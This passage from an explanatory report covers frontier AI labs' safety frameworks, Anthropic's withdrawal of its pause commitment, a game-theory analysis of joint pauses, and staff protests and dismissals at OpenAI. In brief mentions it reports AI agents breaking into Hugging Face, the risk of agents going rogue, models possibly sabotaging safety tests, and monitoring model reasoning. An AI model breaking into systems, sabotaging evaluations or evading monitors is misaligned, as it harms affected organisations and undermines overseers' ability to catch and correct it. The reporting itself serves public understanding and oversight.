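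METR probably deserves as much credit as Anthropic for other labs' safety frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* offers labs help with their frameworks and includes sample drafts, so two companies with similar policies may both have learned from METR rather than from each other. If so, some of what looks like competition between labs was persuasion by safety-minded researchers who had a finished proposal to offer.

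### What rivals copied

Some of the copying extended to the frameworks' contents. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons concerned people with basic scientific training, and OpenAI's "High" threshold describes nearly the same group. Microsoft's mentions a "medium-skilled actor" with a science education. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 had some form of deployment safeguards, accountability and plans for updates, and eleven covered the security of model weights.

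Agreement was lower on the parts that could delay a product. Nine of the twelve frameworks described dangerous capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven said how testers would draw out a model's full abilities. Cohere's framework mostly covers serious harms such as malware, illegal discrimination and sexual material involving children, but does little to prepare for an AI catastrophe. Saying that twelve companies have a safety framework therefore overstates how far the idea spread.

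Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere worst with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because AI is a new field and those industries have had decades of practice. The researchers scored what the companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do.

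A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If a race to the top were spreading good practices quickly between rivals, the typical company should have been much closer to that figure after two years. The gap was widest for governance, where matching the best would give 75% and the median was 20%. Technical difficulty can't explain that gap, because setting up an audit or appointing a risk officer needs no scientific breakthrough.

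Most of the practices that failed to spread give someone the power to constrain executives. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. G42, an Emirati company, promised annual outside audits. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI made no such promise. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

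### Did the frameworks change what companies did?

Karnofsky's strongest evidence comes from inside Anthropic. He believes its models are much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons than they would be without the policy. Researchers prioritized the company's constitutional classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into products, other teams dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and outside companies that sold access to Claude had to run them too. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public commitment backed by the company's leaders made it easier to get their help.

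He also saw the policy make safeguards harder to weaken. Anthropic had published a report explaining why its ASL-3 protections were good enough. When people later proposed exemptions from the filters, colleagues pointed out that the company would have to explain them in the next update.

Karnofsky has an interest in praising a policy he helped invent, but he includes facts that embarrass him and his employer. He isn't sure the jailbreak work was worth the effort, and he thinks the focus on protecting model weights may have led Anthropic to neglect duller security improvements. Most seriously, he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to judge that models hadn't reached the next thresholds, because the policy would then have required an extremely costly slowdown. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision as a result, but a company's judgment about whether its own models have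 crossed a threshold is least reliable when crossing it would hurt the company most.

His claim about other companies is broader, and he gives less detail to support it. He says that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards has had "quite a significant impact on company behavior". The best example outside Anthropic is OpenAI, which in July 2025 treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons and added safeguards before releasing it. Like Anthropic two months earlier, it did so as a precaution, without firm proof. OpenAI was probably not copying Anthropic's decision, because it had already reported in February that its deep research system was close to the threshold. Still, OpenAI had acted on an if-then commitment, which is more significant than publishing one.

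Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, drew the opposite conclusion in the comments on Karnofsky's essay. "If-then commitments are dead," he wrote, arguing that no company or country had really signed up to them. In his view, a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it likes hasn't made one. He compared such a company to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and sends the messages to strangers.

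Habryka also thought the approach had used people and money that could have gone into warning politicians and slowing AI directly. He estimated that about 60% of the safety field's talent and funding had moved to such plans. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, replied that few of her staff had come from full-time technical safety jobs. Karnofsky added that demands for an immediate pause had achieved even less.

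Habryka is right about the hardest promise, the commitment to pause, which Anthropic removed in February 2026. He overstates his case about the other promises, because Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards when their thresholds required them. Nobody can settle the argument about wasted effort without knowing what the same people would have achieved by lobbying, and Habryka's 60% figure is only his impression.

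Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies. He now thinks that committed employees at some companies do something good, and that rival companies then feel pressure to match whatever outsiders can see. His newer view fits the evidence better, but it also implies that companies will neglect anything outsiders can't see.

### Grades and compliance

The newest independent grades are no better than the older ones. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top overall scores, out of about four, as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. For the quality of safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got the best grade, a B−, and two companies failed. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and several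 of its graders are prominent critics of the labs, so a friendlier panel might have given higher marks. But the panel made specific criticisms. It wanted measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who could stop a release.

Companies have also loosened existing commitments in their frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions from seven companies and found 306 cases in which a company had significantly changed an existing commitment. In 75% of them, the company had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. Counting these as changes lowers the share that loosened something to just under half, so the figures don't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

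One of Google DeepMind's thresholds described AI that could speed up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the pace of 2020–2024. The next version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Outsiders often can't find such changes without comparing the documents line by line. For 64% of the significant changes, readers couldn't tell from the company's own explanation that the particular commitment had changed in that direction. For 30%, the explanation didn't even mention the general area. Zhu relied heavily on Claude to classify the changes, and no second person checked the classifications. The 64% figure barely changed when he reviewed the disputed cases, but the 30% figure is much less certain because it was 53% before that review.

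Whether companies obey their frameworks is harder to establish, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged the risk minimal. Its revised policy extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six. There were sensible reasons for this, since rushed tests are worse, but it also made the deadline easier to meet.

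Outside access is a more promising development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four let METR study systems they were using internally, which is more than most of their written frameworks required.

### The missing reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

By 2025, labs usually published a model card or system card with each major model, describing the tests and their results. Two releases that year show what public criticism could achieve when a company skipped this step.

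Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March without a model card. It called the release experimental and said a card would follow when the model became generally available. Journalists and policy researchers objected that people were already using it. In mid-April Google published a short card that didn't mention its safety framework, then followed it at the end of the month with a fuller version that included results from the framework's tests. Google had always said it would publish a card, so the criticism may only have led it to publish sooner. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. In November Google published a separate report on its framework tests for Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests its practice had improved.

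At xAI, Elon Musk's lab, the pressure came from staff at rival labs. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release without documentation "reckless". On 20 August, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and the final version of its safety framework, which it had promised for May. It also published cards for its next models that autumn.

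The researchers' criticism probably influenced xAI, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may have too. On 31 July xAI had agreed to sign the code's safety chapter, which requires a framework and reports on models. xAI didn't say which influenced it.

xAI's August framework was also weak. It watered down, without explanation, an earlier commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. It did set a firm limit on lying, of less than half the cases on a test called MASK, but in June 2026 xAI replaced that limit with general language about acceptable risk. The following month the Future of Life Institute's graders found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, and nothing tying its thresholds to release decisions. Outsiders could see that a report was missing, and shaming got xAI to publish one, but it had much less effect on the work the report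 was supposed to describe.

### From voluntary practice to law

The frameworks had a clearer effect on legislation. In October 2023, Christiano predicted in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies would make effective regulation more likely but couldn't replace it. Karnofsky later found that officials were much more willing to require practices developers already followed than ones nobody had tried.

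California is the best example. In September 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue developers whose models caused a catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and they can't punish staff for raising serious concerns.

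New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban and follows California's more closely. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

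These laws require companies to have a framework, which Anthropic's example could not do. But they leave the most important choices to the companies, which set their own thresholds and then have to respect them. None of the three laws sets a level of capability at which every developer must hold back a model, or lists the safeguards that a dangerous model needs.

SB 53 may reward vague frameworks, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. A promise to finish a test within three months is much easier to break than a promise to test "as appropriate." But the fine is small, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the companies the law covers. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

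The rules on revisions are also loose. California gives a developer thirty days to publish a significantly changed framework and justify the changes, but it doesn't require a list of them. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of significant changes in the three revisions Zhu could check from before the law took effect, and 67% in the five from afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made disclosure worse, but there is no sign that it helped. Zhu proposes that companies list every changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. Without such a list, auditors who work only from a company's current framework won't notice the promises it has dropped.

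## Why did promises to stop fail under competition?

A promise to stop is the most demanding commitment in any safety framework. Anthropic made that promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped it on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0. The promise never led to a pause while it was in force.

### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic committed in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable faster than it could protect them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

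Anthropic's promise to stop always had an exception, which widened over time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to pass one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The promise therefore already depended on what rivals did.

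### What replaced it

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the ASL-3 filters against chemical and biological weapons, but gave up its promise to have stronger safeguards ready before it built more dangerous models, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

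The two lists differ most for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states couldn't use it, or steal it, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, monitor all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results.

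Two new kinds of document support the plan. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't have to meet. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its rivals are creating similar risks anyway, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

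Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect the balance of power.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
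| All its close rivals have strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close and at least one has weak safeguards | No delay |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out. It describes the situation that safety-minded researchers fear most, and the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by waiting.

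Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to convince anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

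All three relied on the claim that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen. It dropped the promise because it expected the promise to conflict with keeping up with competitors.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he emphasized competition less than the company did, and bad design more. The old policy's goals were based on what would make the risk low, regardless of whether Anthropic could achieve them. Resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be difficult but achievable, so that goal motivated people. The next level seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models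 might well reach that level within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready without something like a pause, potentially lasting years.

He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would probably do more harm than good. The company couldn't yet prove its models were dangerous, so people would mostly think it was raising a false alarm. Some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. He didn't believe a policy like this would lead any frontier lab to slow down significantly by itself, and he thought it better to admit that.

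The original plan also relied on governments. Karnofsky and others had hoped that voluntary policies would lead to laws binding every developer, and in the autumn of 2023 that seemed plausible. By 2026 several laws required companies to have a framework, but Karnofsky saw nothing close to a law requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. The European Union's code of practice is a partial exception. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves.

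Karnofsky feared that keeping the promise until it became impossible to keep, and only then using the exception, would teach other developers that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Many critics drew that lesson from the February revision anyway.

His argument is strong on computer security, where even his critics agree the old goal was unrealistic, but it is weaker as a reason to drop every unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic could have kept one for a narrower danger, such as clear evidence that a model was sabotaging its own safety tests. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't specify good conditions in advance with any confidence. He has a private document describing when a unilateral pause might be right, but outsiders can't hold a company to conditions they haven't seen. Williams and Freund suggested less demanding promises that Anthropic could have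 made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve any release above a certain level of capability.

### Had staff called the promise binding?

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka complained mainly about what Anthropic employees had told him. He wrote that when he asked about the earlier impression that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier forward, they said it had been vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

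In 2023 a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read the policy. After the revision, Hubinger said he had only been describing the text, which did state its conditions, and had never claimed that it wouldn't change. That is a fair reading of his words but a poor answer to the critic, who wanted to know what Anthropic would do.

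Habryka also believes the promise misled people about China. He had told Anthropic employees that protecting a model from state-backed hackers was impossible, and they advised him to defer to the company's security experts. Meanwhile, he says, people argued to him that America had to build powerful AI first. When he objected that China would steal it, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. If he is right, a promise nobody could keep made racing look safer than it was. But the evidence is mostly his own memory, and another commenter, who had discussed AI security with funders and policy groups, had never heard anyone cite Anthropic's policy in such arguments.

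People who had defended the old policy conceded a good deal. Karnofsky accepted that the policy had easily given the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Hubinger said people should now put less weight on the theory behind such policies, because it had depended on regulation that had become very unlikely. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, wrote, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". A commenter who still disagreed with parts of Habryka's argument said that Habryka's view of these policies had held up better than their own.

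The critics made concessions too. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wanted the company to stop building more capable models and campaign for a pause, but thought that stopping merely because of an old promise would look like self-sabotage. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change well before it needed to break the promise. He still thought the company should face consequences for having made it, and that readers should treat its new commitments as statements of intent. He added that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost.

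The two sides agree that the promise was a mistake but disagree about what Anthropic owes the people who relied on it. This matters because any future agreement between labs to slow down will require each to believe the others, and Anthropic has made its own promises harder to believe.

Under the replacement, Anthropic had met two Roadmap goals by 2 April 2026. It had launched its security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, and the company has since set more detailed goals for those projects. Later in April, it gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the same basic structure, including the section of industry recommendations and the appendix on competitors.

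### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI had made its safeguards depend on its rivals ten months before Anthropic's change. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

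These conditions rule out copying the most careless lab. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and "more protective" could mean only slightly more. The test of added risk also has a flaw when several companies use it. Suppose one lab releases a model that gives terrorists useful help, and four others each conclude that weakening their filters would add very little to the existing danger. Each might be right about its own decision, but a terrorist would then have five places to look for help, and a regulator who shut down the first lab would still have to deal with the other four.

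### A game between two labs

A simple game shows why a lab might refuse to pause even if it would like every lab to pause. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a better result for the lab that is choosing.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Lab races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

First suppose that racing alone is worth 4 to a lab, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market. If the rival pauses, the lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, the lab gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. The lab should therefore race whatever it expects its rival to do, and so should the rival. Each ends up with 1, although each could have had 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

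Now suppose that racing alone pays only 2, because the lab fears that it would lose control of whatever it built in a hurry. If the rival pauses, pausing is now better, by 3 to 2. If the rival races, racing is still better. The decision depends on *p*, the chance that the rival pauses:

- Pausing is worth 3*p* on average.
- Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + *p*.

Pausing is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is more than one half. If *p* is 60%, for example, pausing is worth 1.8 and racing is worth 1.6.

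More rivals make this much harder. Suppose the lab has four rivals, each with an independent 85% chance of pausing, and the pause fails if any one of them races. The chance that all four pause is 0.85⁴, or about 52%, so pausing is barely the better choice. With a fifth rival, the chance falls to 44% and the lab should race, even though it expects each rival to pause.

In these terms, convincing a builder that the technology is dangerous can reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, but it does not raise *p*.

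### What verification and law would change

Verification gives each lab a reliable way to check that the others have stopped. If it raised confidence in each of the four rivals from 85% to 98%, the chance of a complete pause would rise from 52% to 92%. That would be enough to make pausing the better choice when racing alone is worth 2. When racing alone is worth 4, being sure that the others have paused doesn't help, because cheating is still worth more than joining them. Verification could still help indirectly if it caught a cheating lab quickly, since the others could restart within days and the cheater would never gain the lead that made racing worth 4.

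A law can change the scores. A penalty of 2 for racing would cut the score for racing alone from 4 to 2, and the score for racing alongside a rival from 1 to −1. Pausing would then be better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, provided the lab expected to be penalized. If inspectors caught only one cheat in four, a penalty of 2 would lower a cheat's score by only 0.5 on average, and racing would again be the better choice. A law against racing therefore needs verification, and it has to apply to every serious competitor, including those in other countries.

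Existing laws do little of this. California's fines are trivial next to the value of leading the industry, and a framework doesn't have to include a promise to pause.

### Where the game misleads

In the game, every lab would rather see everyone pause than everyone race. Karnofsky doesn't think that describes the real competition. He says some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as a chance to overtake. If such a company also thinks the danger is imaginary, it would prefer a race to a joint pause. Even if it were assured that its rivals would stop too, it would stop only if a law required it to or it changed its mind.

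The chances aren't independent either, because labs watch each other and one frightening incident could persuade all of them to pause at once. If the four rivals always made the same decision, the chance that all of them paused would be 85% rather than 52%. Other labs may also refuse to make new agreements with a lab that has cheated on one, which lowers the reward for racing alone.

Labs also have more than two choices. A company can delay one model, restrict who uses it or stop one kind of training, and a short pause may set it back very little. OpenAI paused some work in the summer of 2026, after an incident with its own models, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The game is most useful for understanding long pauses, where a lab risks falling behind its rivals.

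A company that is ahead has more to lose by stopping, but Karnofsky argues that it is also the most credible party to propose that everyone stop, because nobody can accuse it of asking for time to catch up. Others can still accuse it of trying to lock in its lead, and in June 2026 Anthropic's critics raised similar doubts about its motives.

### Anthropic's call for a joint pause

On 4 June, less than four months after withdrawing its own promise, Anthropic proposed a way for several labs to stop together. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, set out the proposal and reported how much of the company's code Claude was writing. Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company admitted that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Anthropic feared that small faults in today's models could grow as models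 built their successors, until people lost control.

Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It set out what a credible pause would need:

- several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopping under the same conditions;
- a way for each to verify that the others had stopped;
- agreed rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

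An agreement between labs to pause would be hard to verify because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and the chips have many other uses. A lab that secretly carried on could take the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree on inspections for their intermediate-range missiles, but countries took decades to build the trust and equipment for such arrangements. One lab could pause immediately on its own, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change which company was in front.

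Anthropic asked for the means to pause, and said "we expect that we would" use them if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This was a prediction about its own behaviour, and it depended on a condition that nobody could yet meet. News coverage made the proposal sound bolder. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described a call for the major labs to slow down or stop.

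Nolan and Fudan University pointed to the timing. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, and had reportedly filed the confidential paperwork only days earlier. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". The magazine also found that the proposal gave few specifics.

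The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) questioned the danger itself. It said Anthropic's reasoning seemed more rational than earlier calls for a pause but reflected the same underlying worry. It noted that people who had once predicted extinction were now predicting the end of human jobs, while American unemployment was only 4.3%. The unemployment rate is a reasonable reply to claims that mass unemployment has already arrived, but it has little bearing on whether people could control a system that builds its own successors.

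The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss, because a company about to sell shares benefits from seeming both powerful and responsible. Yet warning that governments may need to halt its main product is an unlikely way to attract investors. Anthropic could have made its sincerity easier to judge by publishing the exact conditions under which it would stop, or by letting outsiders inspect its own training runs first. Inspection alone wouldn't have required it to slow down, though it would have had to protect its trade secrets. Instead it promised research and a series of discussions. "Pacing the Frontier", which employees signed in July, also left the agreement itself for later.

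### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, The Next Web reported. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to alert each other to serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or shared limit on risk, and The Next Web's headline included a safety group's complaint that it was too weak.

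The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call. A pause among the signatories would therefore leave out Google, one of the three companies with the strongest public models, and the two governments able to enforce a pause where most frontier labs work. The promised alerts could still be useful, because a lab that hears quickly about a rival's accident has better evidence of the danger and perhaps a better idea of whether the rival will stop. But the Paris Call doesn't oblige any company to hold back a model, so it can't show whether the signatories would keep a promise to do so.

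Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The US and China, the two governments that matter most, have also begun to talk. President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen that month and said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both can endorse that principle without letting anyone inspect their training runs.

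## What did resignations and staff protests achieve?

A frontier lab's researchers watch its training runs every day, while governments and rival companies have no reliable way to inspect them. The lab also can't build its next model without its researchers. Worried employees therefore have better evidence than outside critics and can also refuse to help, though they may lose a lot by speaking out or refusing.

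### What it costs to object

An employee who thinks the company is being reckless has roughly four choices.

| Choice | What the employee keeps | What the employee gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay and argue | Pay, inside knowledge and a say in decisions | Some freedom to criticise in public, and distance from work that may make dangerous models more capable |
| Leave quietly | Good relations with the company and future employers | Any say in decisions, and the chance to warn people |
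| Leave and speak | The freedom to tell the public | Any say in decisions, and possibly money and future jobs |
| Disclose confidential information | The ability to show evidence instead of only describing it | Legal safety, and the job if the company finds out |

Frontier labs pay their staff partly in shares, which employees earn, or "vest", in stages. Anyone who resigns gives up the shares that haven't vested yet, so leaving a few months early can be very expensive. Before May 2024, people who left OpenAI and spoke out also risked losing the shares they had already vested.

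### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI wanted departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and under its paperwork those who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused. His shares were worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

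Jan Leike left in mid-May, within hours of Sutskever, with whom he had led the Superalignment team. On 17 May he wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, the news site Vox revealed the terms of the exit agreements, which even forbade people to say that they had signed one. OpenAI gave way within a week:

- On 18 May, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat.
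- On 22 May, Vox published company documents that contained such terms and carried Altman's signature.
- On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that their vested shares were safe whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

No other staff protest has produced such a clear result. OpenAI changed a specific practice six days after the public learned of it, and chief executive Sam Altman's embarrassment is a good sign that the exposure mattered. Altman said the company had already been correcting its paperwork for about a month, but Kokotajlo had refused to sign at roughly the time that work began, so his refusal may have prompted it too.

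That summer Habryka accused Anthropic, a rival, of having hidden agreements of its own. An Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some severance deals had included them, and said the company wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

The demand was unusually easy to meet because OpenAI could satisfy it with an email, without delaying a model. Employees who had no fears about AI also had a reason to object, since the company could have used the same terms against them.

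Leike had wanted more computing power for the Superalignment team, and he didn't get it. But on 28 May OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee, perhaps partly in response to the departures. When it announced the committee, OpenAI also said it had begun training its next frontier model.

### From "Right to Warn" to the law

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released former staff from non-disparagement agreements, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

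The letter asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture that lets staff criticise the company in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

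OpenAI had already conceded most of the first request. The others addressed a gap in the law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but the risks that worried these employees weren't yet illegal. A researcher who told a regulator that a model might help someone make a biological weapon could have had little protection, even if the warning was correct.

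California partly closed this gap with SB 53. Since January 2026, the law has protected certain employees who report a serious danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken another law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which is close to part of the letter's second request. The letter was not solely responsible for these changes, since California's Senate had approved whistleblower protections two weeks before it appeared, in the bill that the governor later vetoed.

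The protection is also narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 restricted who qualified and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who discovered the same risk might not qualify. Congress had considered broader federal protection since 2025 but had not passed it when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

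Even under a broad law, retaliation would be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns can tell who is right.

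### Three dismissals in October 2026

The same difficulty arose on a larger scale that autumn. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped OpenAI investigate the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

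Each of the three gave an account of what had happened:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had ignored her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.
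- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, so that people can catch a bad plan before a model carries it out. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" in how the three handled sensitive information, and that this went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised their work and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. But OpenAI didn't publicly identify which policies they had broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a digest of the press coverage, found no report of an outside review of either side's account.

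All three had posted in September in favour of pacing or about safety concerns, which fits their suspicion of retaliation. But speaking out can't be the whole explanation, because about 350 OpenAI employees had signed the statement on pacing in July and the company fired very few people. Close contact with an outside auditor is rarer. A company can have good reasons to be strict about such contact, since the person responsible for it handles some of the company's most sensitive material, but it can also have reasons to dislike a thorough audit. Someone both sides trust could examine the evidence confidentially and settle much of this.

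Until then, the dismissals may discourage other staff even if OpenAI acted properly. Employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke can protect themselves only by keeping more distance from outside evaluators. In their open letter of 8 October, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI might use the case to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. They asked it to keep its models' reasoning readable and to fulfil its promise to place outside auditors within the company. OpenAI, which had just removed two of the people who worked most closely on these issues, agreed with both recommendations.

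California's law probably wouldn't have helped Korbak. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people within the company who can act on the problem, but it doesn't list independent evaluators such as METR.

### The second $25 million

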